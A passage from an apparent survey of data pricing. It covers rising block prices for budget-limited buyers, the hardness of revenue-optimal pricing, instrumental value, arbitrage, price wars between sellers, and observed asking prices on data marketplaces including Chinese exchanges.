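Charging this way can earn the seller more than a single price. Suppose one buyer values the full table at 5 dollars and can spend 2, while another values it at 8 and can spend 6.80. With the two blocks, the first buyer takes 400,000 rows for 2 dollars and the second takes everything for 6.80, so the seller earns 8.80. At a single price of 5 dollars per million rows, the seller earns 7.00, because the richer buyer pays only 5. At a single price of 8, the seller earns 6.80, because the poorer buyer buys nothing.

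*Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, September 2026), by the same team, proved that this pattern is general. For any price schedule, there is one with rising blocks that earns at least as much from every buyer. The proof starts from a problem that can arise when the price of extra data rises and then falls, which is that a buyer with a slightly smaller budget may spend much less. Suppose a whole dataset is worth 2 to a buyer, and part of it is worth proportionally less. The seller charges at a rate of 1 for the first 40 percent, 3.5 for the next 20 percent and 1 again for the rest, so the whole dataset costs 1.5. A buyer with 1.5 to spend takes all of it. A buyer with 1.3 can reach only 80 percent, for a gain of 0.3. It gains 0.4 by stopping at 40 percent, so it does that and spends only 0.4.

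The seller replaces the expensive stretch and the cheap one with a single rate of 1.83. The whole dataset still costs 1.5, but the buyer with a budget of 1.3 now spends all of it. After merging every such pair of stretches, the seller raises the rate in each block to the nearest value that some buyer places on the data. No buyer changes its mind at the higher rate, so revenue can only go up.

The two theories give opposite advice because their buyers and costs differ.

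| Assumption | Maskin and Riley | The 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each further record | falls | constant |
| Cost of supplying it | positive | zero |
| What buyers can spend | as much as they like | a fixed budget |

The price rises because buyers have budgets. Without budgets, the revenue from each slice of the dataset would be its price multiplied by the number of buyers who value it at least that highly, so the same price would be best for every slice.

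The assumption that each record has a constant value is the weakest of these, because accuracy flattens as data accumulates. The theorem still holds if all the buyers' models share one learning curve and the seller measures quantity by improvement in accuracy instead of by records. But the price per record may then need to fall with volume instead of rising. Suppose the two buyers above were buying posts and valued the full improvement at 5 and 8. The first 40 percent of the improvement would still cost 2 and the rest 4.80. On the text-sorting curve, the first 40 percent takes only about 4.5 of the hundred units, so those units would cost 0.45 each and the other 95.5 would cost 0.05 each. The price of accuracy would rise with volume while the price per post fell by almost 90 percent. A seller that applied the advice about rising blocks to records could therefore raise its prices where it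 should lower them.

### How hard it is to find the best prices

A seller with one dataset and a short list of possible buyers can find its best single price by trial. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, February 2026) shows that the seller only has to try prices that equal some buyer's value. With several datasets, it has to try every combination of these prices, because a buyer that spends its budget on one dataset has less for the others. Twenty buyers and four datasets give 160,000 combinations, and twenty buyers and twenty datasets give about $10^{26}$.

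The February paper proves that finding the prices that maximize revenue is "APX-hard". This means that no fast method can guarantee more than some fixed percentage, below 100, of the maximum revenue (unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt). Two fast methods give weaker guarantees. One prices the datasets one at a time, always choosing the price that adds most to revenue, and earns at least half of the maximum. It works even if new datasets keep arriving. A more elaborate method that uses random choices guarantees about 63 percent on average.

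For ordinary goods, when buyers have budgets and a constant value per unit, the price at which demand equals supply also earns the seller the most, and a computer can find it quickly. For data, that price can earn far less than a lower one. In the paper's example, one buyer values a dataset at 2 and all the others value it at 1.9, with budgets to match. Demand fits supply only at a price of 2 or more, which earns at most 2. With 100 buyers, a price of 1.9 earns 190, because the seller can sell each of them a copy.

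Block prices make the calculation easy again. With a single price per dataset, the seller must price the whole dataset at one buyer's value, and these all-or-nothing choices make the problem hard. With blocks, the seller can price 40 percent of a dataset at one buyer's value and 60 percent at another's, which turns the search into a linear program that standard software can solve quickly. Across all datasets, the total number of price changes between blocks never needs to exceed the number of buyers, so a seller with 1,000 datasets and 50 buyers can keep a single price on at least 950 of them.

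Pricing data in blocks can earn a seller almost twice as much as a single price, but only in extreme cases. Suppose nine buyers value a dataset at 1 and can spend 0.99, while a tenth values it at 891 and can spend 9.90. The seller charges 0.99 for the first 99 percent of the data and 8.91 for the last 1 percent. All ten buyers spend their full budgets, which earns the seller 18.81, compared with 9.91 from the best single price. This example requires a buyer that values the data at 90 times what it can spend, and such a firm could presumably borrow the money.

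Chaudhury and colleagues found much smaller gains in a test on California housing records from the 1990 census. They split the data into four products (income, building, population and location) and simulated buyers that each wanted to predict house prices in a different part of the state. Block prices earned at most 10 percent more than the best single prices, and no price list needed more than ten price changes. The budgets were invented, and the test assumed that each record adds the same value because nobody knows how to solve the case where the value varies. A seller that finds block prices hard to explain would probably lose little by using single prices instead.

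### Pricing data by what the buyer already knows

All these price lists treat a buyer's existing data as hidden information that lowers what the buyer will pay. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, include the buyer's existing data in the definition of value. They define a dataset's instrumental value as how much it improves a particular decision, given what the decision maker already knows. For example, New York Times articles are worth less to a chatbot company that already has articles from the Washington Post.

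They show that a measure of this kind corresponds to some real decision if it meets three conditions. No data must be worth nothing, data must never have negative value, and the expected total must not depend on the order in which the buyer gets two datasets. Reduction in uncertainty meets all three. In Bayesian linear regression, where the buyer predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of known features and has a normally distributed belief about the weights, the value of a dataset is

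$$\frac12\ln\frac{x^T\Sigma_q x}{x^T\left(\Sigma_q^{-1}+X^T\Sigma^{-1}X\right)^{-1}x}.$$

Here $x$ describes the case the buyer wants to predict, $\Sigma_q$ is the buyer's current uncertainty about the weights, $X$ lists the features of the records for sale, and $\Sigma$ contains their noise variances. The numerator is the variance of the prediction before the purchase, and the denominator is the variance after it.

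Suppose a buyer is estimating one number with variance 1, and each record has a noise variance of 1. The first record cuts the variance to a half and has an instrumental value of 0.35. The second cuts it to a third and has an instrumental value of 0.20. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of arrival, gives each record 0.27, which overstates what the second adds for a buyer that already has the first. It can also give a positive value to a copy of data the buyer already owns. The instrumental value also takes only one extra training run to calculate.

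A record's value depends as much on the buyer's purpose as on the data the buyer already has. If the buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown numbers, each with variance 1, a record of the difference between them is worth nothing. In the paper's example, one record that combines the numbers in equal proportions cuts the variance of the sum from 2 to 2/17 and is worth 1.42.

None of these figures depends on the measured results. A seller can therefore tell buyers which cases it will measure, and buyers can calculate the data's value without seeing the results. This would avoid the verification paradox, provided both sides trust the regression model and the stated noise.

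### What a seller earns by tailoring the data

A seller that can produce data to order, such as a labelling company, can use this measure to charge every buyer the full value of the data. Ai and colleagues let the buyer name the case it cares about. The seller measures that case $n$ times and charges $\tfrac12\ln\big((\sigma^2+n)/\sigma^2\big)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one measurement. With eight measurements and a variance of 1, the price is 1.10, which is what the data is worth to a buyer that names the case it really cares about. A buyer that named a case halfway between its own and an unrelated one would pay the same 1.10 for data worth 0.29 to it.

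A seller with a fixed archive can't do quite as well. If it gave everyone all the records, each buyer would claim to care about whichever case had the lowest price. The paper proposes selling each buyer one weighted average of the records, chosen to suit the case that buyer named. The seller then earns at most $\ln\kappa$ less than the full value, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the archive covers different cases and equals 1 when coverage is perfectly even. But the guarantee is weak for small sales. At $\kappa=3$, the possible loss is 1.10, as much as the entire price in the example above.

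These results also assume that the collector knows most things about the buyers. Every buyer starts with the same uncertainty, puts the same money value on reducing it and can afford to pay, and buyers differ only in the case they want to predict. A labelling company whose customers also differ in $V$ would have to charge some of them less than the data is worth to them, as in the Maskin and Riley example.

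### Splitting orders, sharing copies and combining versions

When the price per row rises with the amount bought, buyers have a reason to split an order across several accounts and pay the low rate each time. Chaudhury and colleagues argue that this doesn't work with data, since each account would receive the same records. That is true if the seller always delivers the same first block. If buyers can choose their rows, three accounts could collect the whole million-row table in the earlier example for 5 dollars instead of 6.80. Random samples are fairly safe at these prices. Two accounts that each draw 400,000 random rows would pay 4 dollars in total for about 640,000 different rows, which one account could buy for 3.92.

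Sharing is harder to stop because data is non-rival. In the example with royalties, two small buyers could together buy the large package for 7.81, and each would get all 22.8 units for 3.91. This problem affects fixed fees, discounts and rising blocks. Only the contract and some way of detecting copies protect the seller, unless it sells answers instead of records.

Some sellers instead offer cheaper versions with fewer columns or with random noise added. Buyers may then be able to combine cheap versions into the expensive one, which is called arbitrage. In *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an advertiser that wants a table of target customers. The rows for men and the rows for women cost 1,000 each, while the complete table costs 3,000, so nobody would buy the complete table.

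Pricing by noise level can fail in the same way. In another example, a sales forecast with a noise variance of 1 costs 500 and one with a variance of 2 costs 200. A buyer can average two independent copies of the noisier forecast to get a variance of 1 for 400. To prevent this, a version with half the noise variance must cost at most twice as much. Bo and Chang's privacy pricing rule, which sets the price inversely proportional to the variance, exactly meets this limit. A simpler defense is to add the noise once and sell everyone the same noisy file, because averaging identical copies doesn't reduce the noise. This isn't possible when a service generates fresh noise for each query.

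Wu and colleagues also show that a bundle of cheap products may serve a particular buyer's decision better for the money than the full dataset, even if it can't reproduce that dataset. A seller therefore has to check more than whether cheap products can rebuild an expensive one. Finding the best menu that accounts for every such bundle is hard in general, though a fast method gets close when there are only a few kinds of buyer and a few possible decisions. A seller can also offer only the complete data at one price, so that buyers have nothing to combine. This is already the best choice when buyers differ only in $V$ and copying is free.

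### The temptation to cut the price later

Buyers who expect a cheaper second offer will wait for it, whether the seller posts a price list or a single unit price. The Coase conjecture describes the extreme case, in which a seller that can't commit to its prices ends up charging what the least interested buyer would pay.

Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, asks whether data brokers face the same problem. In the model, a broker sells lists of consumers to a producer whose costs it doesn't know. A producer with lower costs can profitably serve more consumers, so it wants a longer list. The answer depends on whether the broker can offer a full menu of lists and prices at once. If it can, it sells immediately to every kind of producer at the prices it would have chosen with full commitment. The producer gains nothing by waiting, because the broker has no remaining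 buyers to offer a discount to.

If the broker can make only one offer at a time, many outcomes are possible. It may sell at once for what the highest-cost producer would pay, or it may work down through a series of offers and earn almost as much as with a full menu. The second outcome depends on the broker's reputation for keeping to its sequence, because if it ever departs from the sequence, producers will accept only the low price from then on.

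Li finds that this range of outcomes arises because extra names cost the broker nothing to include and buyers can ignore the names they can't use. Several lists are therefore equally good for the buyers who remain, so the broker can believably keep its offer unchanged after the best customers have bought. If better quality cost more to supply, the broker would have one best offer for the remaining buyers, and everyone could predict it.

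The difference between the worst of these outcomes and a full menu may be small for the broker. If consumers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the producer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, Li's formulas give the broker 3.20 per consumer in the worst outcome and 3.23 with a full menu. The difference would be larger if producers' costs varied more, but under Li's assumptions it stays below about 5 percent whenever valuations and costs are both evenly spread and costs start at zero.

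## When several sellers and several buyers compete

The price rules for a single collector assume that buyers can't get similar data elsewhere. A collector with rivals has to watch what they charge, which is harder than it is for ordinary goods because data can be copied. A collector never runs out of data to sell, so a small price cut can win every buyer. A steelmaker that undercuts its rivals soon runs out of steel, and the rivals keep the remaining customers without matching its price.

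If two collectors sell identical records and copying is free, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to zero. If the records differ and some buyers are much richer than others, the price war can stop earlier, and then prices jump back up.

### A price war that never settles

In the August 2026 model by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, each buyer has a fixed budget. The buyer ranks the datasets by value per unit of money, buys as much as it can of the best one, and moves on to the next until the money runs out. Sellers know the buyers' budgets and values. The researchers ask whether any set of unit prices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

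One such market has two sellers, A and B, and eleven buyers. Ten poor buyers have 1 each to spend and value dataset A ten times as much as dataset B. One rich buyer has 10 to spend and wants only A. Any buyer can buy part of a dataset.

1. A charges 10 for its full dataset and B charges 1. Both are equally good value to the poor buyers, and ties go to A. A earns 10 from the rich buyer and 1 from each poor one, 20 in all. B earns nothing.
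2. B cuts its price to 0.99. Each poor buyer now takes all of B first and has 0.01 left for A. B earns 9.90, and A's revenue drops to 10.10.
3. A cuts its price to 9.90, wins the poor buyers back and earns 19.90. B goes to 0.98, and the cuts continue.
4. Once B's price is just below 0.50, A would have to charge less than 5 to win the poor buyers back, which would earn it a little under 15. If it returns to 10 instead, the rich buyer pays 10 and each poor buyer spends its remaining 0.50 on A, for a little over 15. A raises its price.
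5. B no longer needs to be so cheap. It raises its price to just under 1, and the cycle starts again.

Sellers might accept nearly stable prices if they could gain little by changing them, but in this market each seller could gain about 30 percent even at the most stable prices. By the formulas that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues derive, those prices are about 6.51 for A and 0.50 for B. A then earns 11.51 and could earn 15 by raising its price to 10. B earns 5 and could earn almost 6.51 by raising its price to just under 0.65.

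They also prove a stronger result, that in the worst market they construct, at least one seller can always raise its revenue by a factor of more than 1.363, whatever the current prices. That market is extreme, because with 1,000 poor buyers, dataset A would have to be worth 733 times as much to them as B, and the rich buyer would need 860 times a poor buyer's budget. So the theorem shows that stable prices can fail to exist, but it gives little indication of how often that happens. For ordinary goods and buyers with a constant value per unit, the prices at which demand equals supply are also stable among sellers, so the problem doesn't arise.

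### What block prices can and can't fix

Rising block prices help a single seller facing rich and poor buyers, but they don't guarantee stable prices between two sellers.

In one example, two sellers, A and B, face nine poor buyers with 1 each and a rich buyer with 11, so the buyers have 20 in total. Each buyer values the two datasets equally. If both sellers charge a rate of 1 per dataset for the first half and 10 for the second half, each earns 10. Seller B can then switch to a single rate of 9.99. The poor buyers still spend 0.50 with each seller, but the rich buyer now buys all of B's dataset before any of A's second half. B earns 14.49 and A earns 5.51. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that a seller can always earn more than half the money against any price list whose rates rise from block to block, so a seller earning half or less always has a reason to change its prices.

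A weaker guarantee is that some set of block price lists always exists under which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a single unit price.

The first step replaces each seller's price blocks with a lottery over single prices. A seller that charges 1 for the first 40 percent of its data and 2 for the rest would instead charge 1 for all of it with probability 40 percent and 2 for all of it with probability 60 percent. Average revenue changes smoothly with these probabilities, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of lotteries, one per seller, that no seller can improve on by picking one price.

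The second step shows that a seller's blocks earn at least half as much as its lottery, if the rivals keep their blocks. The lottery's revenue from any buyer has two parts. The first comes from prices whose blocks the buyer can afford in full, and the blocks bring in at least as much from those prices. The second comes from higher prices and is at most the money the buyer has left for this seller when it reaches the first block it can't fully afford. Under block pricing, the buyer spends all of that money with the seller. Each part is therefore at most what the buyer spends on the blocks, so the lottery earns at most twice as much as the blocks.

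This guarantee can hold even when a seller could gain 90 percent by changing its price, and it does not cover switches to a different set of blocks. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues defend leaving out these switches by arguing that a seller would struggle to find the best set. Finding it is easy when there is only one seller, but NP-hard when rivals also set prices, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

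### The news-headline simulation

To see how prices behave in a less contrived market, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues simulated news agencies selling headlines to firms that predict stock prices. They split a public dataset of headlines and price movements in two, divided one half at random among the sellers, and used the other half to test predictions. Each buyer cared about its own set of trading days. They trained a logistic regression on each seller's headlines and used the model's errors on a buyer's days to calculate how much that seller's data was worth to the buyer.

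The markets had 5 to 20 buyers and 5 to 25 sellers. In every round, each seller moved a tenth of the way towards its best reply to the others. Prices settled within 137 rounds in every run, and no seller could then earn more by switching to any single price. Sellers used two blocks or fewer on average. Markets with five sellers took longer to settle than markets with ten, probably because one seller's change affects the others more when there are fewer sellers.

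The result is encouraging, but the simulation left out what made the examples unstable. Every buyer had the same budget, so no seller had a reason to raise its price for a richer buyer. The random split made the datasets fairly similar. Sellers could choose from only ten price levels, and the stability test covered single prices, not other block lists. The smallest market had five sellers, while the unstable examples have two.

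### Competition for the people who supply the data

Data collectors often compete to buy data as well as to sell it. *Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi) models firms that buy personal data from consumers and resell it to businesses. If the firms offer generous payments, consumers sell the same data to several of them, and the resale price falls. Because the firms expect this, they offer little, so competition does little to help consumers. When the businesses use the data to extract more money from consumers, the outcome can be the same as under a monopoly.

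Outsiders will find it hard to judge competition among data sellers from prices. Economists often measure it by the markup, the gap between price and the cost of one more unit. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, argue that this doesn't work for data because another copy usually costs nothing, so even a seller with many rivals has a huge markup relative to its cost if it charges anything.

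### How many records sellers choose to make

*The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) studies a version of the market that Agarwal and colleagues designed, in which a platform charges buyers for accuracy and divides the money among the sellers by Shapley value. The sellers decide how many records to produce.

Accuracy follows a power law, $q(n)=Z-An^{-B}$, and each record costs $w$ to make. Here $V$ is the price of accuracy multiplied by the number of buyers who pay it. A single seller keeps all the revenue, so it faces the same problem as a provider buying data, with $w$ in place of the price, and produces

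$$n_1=\left(\frac{VAB}{w}\right)^{1/(1+B)}.$$

On the hand-fitted curve, with $V=10{,}000$ and a cost of 10 per hundred records, output is again about 1,890 records. Doubling $V$ or halving the cost raises it by 55 percent.

Under the Shapley value, each of $S$ sellers making $x$ records is equally likely to arrive in any position. One more record is worth $Vq'(x)$ to it if it arrives first, $Vq'(2x)$ if it arrives second, and so on. Each seller therefore produces until the average of these values equals the cost:

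$$\frac VS\sum_{k=1}^{S}q'(kx)=w.$$

For the power law, total output is then

$$n_S=n_1\,S^{B/(1+B)}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{S}k^{-(1+B)}\right)^{1/(1+B)}.$$

| Sellers | Records each | Records in total | Accuracy | Sellers' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,890 | 1,890 | 74.8% | 7,290 |
| 2 | 1,460 | 2,920 | 75.5% | 7,260 |
| 5 | 960 | 4,780 | 76.1% | 7,130 |
| 10 | 660 | 6,610 | 76.4% | 6,980 |

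When there are more sellers, they produce more data than is good for them as a group. Each seller is paid partly for the accuracy its records would have added if it had arrived first, even though the other sellers' records already provide most of that accuracy. So a seller that expands takes some of its extra income from the others. Buyers get slightly better predictions from the extra data.

Chaintreau and colleagues instead find that total output doesn't depend on the number of sellers, each of which makes an equal share of $n_1$. But they set all the sellers' outputs equal before working out how one seller's profit changes with its own output. This assumes, in effect, that whenever one seller makes another record, all the others do too. Their expression for a seller's marginal revenue, in which only that seller's output changes, leads to the condition above.

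### When nobody produces anything

A market forms only if revenue covers the cost of production. For a single seller at its best quantity, that cost is $BV(Z-q)$, so it breaks even when

$$q=\frac{B}{1+B}\,Z.$$

On the example curve, this is 29 percent accuracy. If records cost so much to make that the seller's best plan would give less than 29 percent accuracy, the seller makes no records.

By this formula, the market survives any cost up to about 160 per record, which is hard to believe. The limit is this high because the fitted curve gives 29 percent accuracy from 18 records, and the model assumes that buyers have no accuracy without the data. If buyers already have rules that are right 60 percent of the time and pay only for the improvement, the market disappears once a record costs more than about 3.

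Chaintreau and colleagues focus mainly on markets with several groups of records, such as text in different languages. If words in one language cost three times as much to produce as words in another and are worth a tenth as much to buyers, a seller produces about 12 percent as many of them. Diminishing returns make this gap in production smaller than the thirtyfold difference in value for money.

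A platform might want to correct this by accepting only datasets with fixed shares for each language. Sellers may then leave, and speakers of the rarer language can end up with less data than before. In the one-seller case, where the formulas hold, a rule of equal shares never has this effect if the seller would have covered every language anyway. Any other fixed shares would shut down at least one possible market. The risk falls as the market grows, and the cost of the rule eventually becomes negligible compared with what everyone earns.

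### When a provider's rival can buy too

So far, a provider's gain from data has depended only on its own accuracy. If customers choose between two services, a provider's gain also depends on what data its rival buys.

Dong, Elzayn and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games*, start from a customer who stays with a service until it makes a mistake and then switches to the other one. Over time, each firm's share of the customer's days is proportional to its rival's error rate. A firm that is right 99.99 percent of the time gets 99 percent of the market against one that is right 99 percent of the time. Because error falls as a power of the amount of data, two firms holding $n_1$ and $n_2$ records split the market so that the first gets

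$$\frac{n_1^b}{n_1^b+n_2^b},$$

where a larger $b$ means that customers react more strongly to differences in quality.

Either firm can buy one extra dataset at a fixed price, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both want it. Suppose the leader holds 2 units of data, the challenger holds 1, and $b=1$. The dataset contains 1 unit and costs 0.15, with the revenue of the whole market set to 1.

| Who tries to buy | Leader's share minus spending | Challenger's share minus spending |
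|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Leader only | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Challenger only | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Both | 0.550 | 0.300 |

The challenger does better by trying to buy, whatever the leader does. The leader wouldn't try to buy at this price if the challenger stayed out, but because the challenger tries, the leader does too. Both end up worse off than if neither had tried. In the example, this happens at any price between 0.083 and 0.167. Between 0.167 and 0.25, either both firms try or neither does, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 0.25, neither tries.

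The leader's expected share falls from 66.7 to 62.5 percent, and Dong and colleagues prove that in this game the stronger firm never gains share on average. They also find that customers would be best off if the leader got the data, because it serves more of them. This doesn't justify monopoly, since in this model a leader with no rival already has every customer and wouldn't buy the data.

The coin toss is unnatural because data can be copied. Dong and colleagues also consider a seller that sells to both firms and report that the same three price ranges remain, but that result doesn't hold in the example above. If both firms hold the extra unit, the leader has 60 percent of the market, so the data is worth only 0.10 to the leader once the challenger has bought it. Both firms buy at prices up to 0.10, but only the challenger buys at prices between 0.10 and 0.167.

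The collector would earn 0.20 by selling to both firms at 0.10 each. An auction for exclusive use would bring in up to 0.25, because each firm would lose that much if the other got the data instead. This is one more reason for collectors to prefer exclusive deals. But the threat of selling to a rival works only while the collector controls the data. *The Source of Data Value* notes that even data that improves buyers' revenue can be hard to charge for if they can get equivalent information elsewhere.

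A firm that buys nothing loses customers when its rival buys. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) therefore subtracts both the price and the harm done by other buyers from each buyer's payoff. In its model, the platform can also add a charge or rebate that depends on everyone's orders, which could in principle make each firm pay for the harm it does to the others.

A provider can even lose customers by having more data. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) simulated competition for users among providers with different numbers of features (columns of data about each case). In one setting, a provider gained 12 percent in market share by having 15 features instead of 3, the number its rivals had. In another, a provider that moved second lost 12.35 percent by having 21 features instead of 9, the number its rivals had. The order of moves had opposite effects in different settings,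 so there is no simple rule about who benefits.

### When the seller competes with the buyer

The seller may itself run a service that competes with the buyer's. For this case, Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, propose a minimum price equal to what the seller loses because the buyer becomes better informed, and a maximum price equal to what the buyer gains. The seller and buyer can trade at any price between the two, and there is no deal if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

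The same reasoning applies to the market-share formula. If the leader sells a copy of one of its 2 units to the challenger, both firms then have 2 units and half the market each. The leader loses 0.167 and the challenger gains the same amount, so no price would benefit both. If the formula is extended to include a third firm that has 1 unit and doesn't buy, the sale reduces the leader's share from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises the buyer's from 0.25 to 0.40. Any price between 0.10 and 0.15 then benefits both of them, while the third firm loses customers. With ten firms in all, the range widens to between 0.015 and 0.076.

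Casaburi and colleagues found this effect of market size in a different game. Players bet on a coin toss, those who guess right split the pot, and one player has a longer record of past tosses to sell. In one example, a trade is possible only with 12 or more players. For some beliefs about the coin, the seller gains even by giving the data away, because the buyer then bets on the opposite outcome from the seller and the two never split the pot. In other cases, the data misleads the buyer so badly that the seller would have to pay the buyer to accept it.

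These stranger results probably don't carry over to training data, because they depend on players sharing a fixed pot and on a short run of tosses pointing the buyer towards the wrong side. The two price limits apply more widely, since they require only an estimate of each firm's profit with and without the sale.

Competitors can also swap data instead of selling it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) splits a firm's profit into the chance that a new client visits it and the chance that it closes the sale. Sharing data always raises the chance of closing a sale, but it can lower the chance of a visit if rivals improve more. The paper allows firms to share only part of their data, and different amounts from one another. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) contrasts data with steel. Two steel producers in the same market have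 similar needs and little to trade, whereas two rivals may find each other's data very useful even though they compete for the same customers.

A firm may want to share data with a rival. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a firm that loses users to an AI company, which can train on the firm's data or buy data from outside experts. In a worked example, the firm shares 68 percent of its data. The AI company then buys nothing from the experts, and the firm keeps some of its users. The firm's data replaces the experts' because the model limits how much data the AI company can hold in total. Without that limit, the AI company could use both.

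### One collector selling to a whole industry

When many firms compete, a data provider has to decide how many of them to serve. *Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) models a single provider that posts one price to many identical firms. A firm that buys the data learns how profitable it will be before it decides how much capital to rent, while a firm without the data has to commit to its capital first and can only adjust its workforce later.

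A firm will pay up to the difference between its expected profit with the data and without it. Groh proves that this difference shrinks as more firms buy. The firms in this model compete for workers and capital, not for customers, and those with data drive up the price of whichever input they rely on more.

If a share $\lambda$ of firms buys and each is willing to pay $D(\lambda)$, the collector earns $\lambda D(\lambda)$. Selling to more firms raises revenue only while the number of buyers rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. Suppose $D=10-3\lambda$. The collector then sells to every firm at a price of 7. If instead $D=10-8\lambda$, selling to every firm would require a price of 2 and earn 2, so the collector charges 5 and sells to 62.5 percent of firms, which earns 3.13.

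The collector sells to every firm when replacing workers with capital is moderately easy, and restricts access when it is very hard or very easy. When it is very hard, restricting access lowers wages. Groh cites evidence that capital and labor complement each other in practice, but the proof gives no figure for how strong this complementarity must be before a collector would restrict access.

If several providers sold the same data instead, its price would fall to zero and every firm would have it.

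## What data marketplaces and AI developers pay

The price formulas require the buyer's learning curve and the value of accuracy to the buyer. Sellers rarely know these, so they usually have to set prices another way. Data marketplaces publish asking prices for thousands of products, and company filings and news reports give the terms of some of the licences AI developers have bought.

### Asking prices in 2021

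*What Is the Price of Data?* (Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2021) was the first systematic survey of asking prices for data. It covered nearly 214,000 products from nine marketplaces and 29 companies that sell their own data. Most were free, and most of the rest had prices set by negotiation. Only 4,162 products, from 443 sellers, had a clear price.

Subscriptions had a median price of $1,417 a month and a maximum of $150,000 a month, while one-off purchases had a median of $2,176 and a maximum of $500,000. Many of the subscriptions under $100 a month were tidied-up copies of free public data, such as company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The 33 products that cost more than $30,000 a month all covered very large numbers of people, places or companies, and 20 of them were updated daily.

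The researchers then trained models to predict a product's price from its listing. The models explained about 84 percent of the variation in prices. Removing all volume information lowered that share by 12 to 14 percentage points, more than removing any other kind of information did. Volume mattered less for healthcare data, where products range from lists of doctors to clinical reports.

### Asking prices in 2026

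The DaDaDa dataset that Sun and colleagues published in 2026 covers 16,147 data products, and 4,929 of them (31 percent) have a public price above zero. Most prices per use are between $0.01 and $100, most one-off prices are between $10 and $10,000, and most subscriptions cost between $100 and $100,000 a year.

Sun and colleagues also predicted prices from listings. Their best model, which combines many small decision trees, explained 83 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price. That figure overstates how precisely the model predicts individual prices, because much of it comes from separating cheap kinds of product from expensive ones. Prices in the dataset run from cents to many thousands of dollars, and the model's inputs include whether a seller charges per use or per year. Its average error is 0.805 on the logarithmic scale, so if the logarithms are natural, a typical prediction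 is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.2.

The collector's best price for the text-sorting posts was 0.309 per unit. Charging 2.2 times that price would cut its revenue by 56 percent, while dividing the price by 2.2 would cut it by 19 percent. A seller relying on a predicted price should therefore start below it.

Predictions are worse for a marketplace the model has never seen. Sun and colleagues trained on eight marketplaces and tested on the ninth, Snowflake. One model still explained 74 percent of the variation, but its typical error grew to a factor of about 4.5. (A second model's reported score is slightly higher but doesn't match its reported error.)

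Dataset size matters much less here than in 2021. Sun and colleagues measured how much each kind of information affects the predicted price. For one-off purchases, the written description has about 16 times as much effect as the number of records. For subscriptions and pay-per-use products, the number of records isn't among the three most important kinds.

The weak link between record counts and prices probably reflects how datasets are listed more than how data is valued. Many sellers don't publish the number of records, and Sun and colleagues fill the gaps with default values. Sellers also often put the size in the description, where Sun and colleagues' model treats it as text. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues entered many of the volumes by hand and counted people, companies and other things separately. A million people and a million temperature readings are very different products, so a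 plain count of records should predict little about price.

Both studies report asking prices, so a product may have sold only at a discount or not at all. Sun and colleagues warn that private discounts, bundles and company-wide contracts are usually invisible. The products without prices may also be more valuable, since negotiating is only worth the trouble for a large sale.

### Whether the price per record falls with volume

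Prices across a marketplace don't follow a single rate per record. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues found that no feature of the data, including volume, had a linear relationship with price. Individual sellers can still use simple pricing rules. One seller of podcast information charges about $0.50 per podcast, regardless of the dataset's size.

Other pricing rules lower the average price per record as the buyer takes more. Zhang and colleagues cite Infochimps, which charged a monthly fee for a set number of queries, so the average cost per query fell as the buyer made more of them, up to the limit. AggData's bundles and its subscription to more than 4,500 datasets have a similar effect. A one-off price for a whole file sets no price per record, and the buyer can't save money by taking only half the records.

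Chaudhury and colleagues recommend block prices that rise with volume for buyers with fixed budgets, but none of the pricing rules in these surveys raises the price per record as volume grows. The evidence is thin because few sellers list the same kind of record in several quantities, which a comparison requires. Even a seller who charges less per record for large orders may not have considered diminishing returns, because a small contract costs about as much to negotiate as a large one.

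Some sellers set prices by who or what the records describe. A seller of data on mobile networks groups countries into price tiers by the size of their economies. A seller of consumer profiles charges more for countries with larger populations and more spending power. Copying a profile from a rich country probably costs no more than copying one from a poor country, so these prices seem to follow what the data is worth to advertisers and phone companies.

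### Chinese data exchanges

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a Chinese government guideline lists data as a factor of production alongside land, labor and capital. Several cities and provinces have set up exchanges to trade data, and DaDaDa includes five of them.

| Exchange | Products | Free | Price by negotiation | Public price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 838 | 0 | 5 | 833, mostly one-off |
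| Canton | 792 | 0 | 778 | 14 |
| Beijing | 714 | 510 | 0 | 202, almost all by usage |
| Guiyang | 669 | 142 | 476 | 51, all by usage |
| Shanghai | 447 | 0 | 447 | 0 |

The Zhejiang data exchange publishes prices for 99 percent of its products, while the Shanghai exchange publishes none. A buyer in Shanghai has to approach each seller to compare their prices.

The five exchanges have 21 percent of the products in DaDaDa but 56 percent of those that charge by usage, the method closest to the unit price in the theoretical models. They have only eight subscriptions in total, while 1,592 of the 1,606 priced products on Amazon's AWS Data Exchange are subscriptions. The underlying data seems unlikely to differ this much, so each marketplace's rules and habits probably influence how sellers charge more than the kind of data does.

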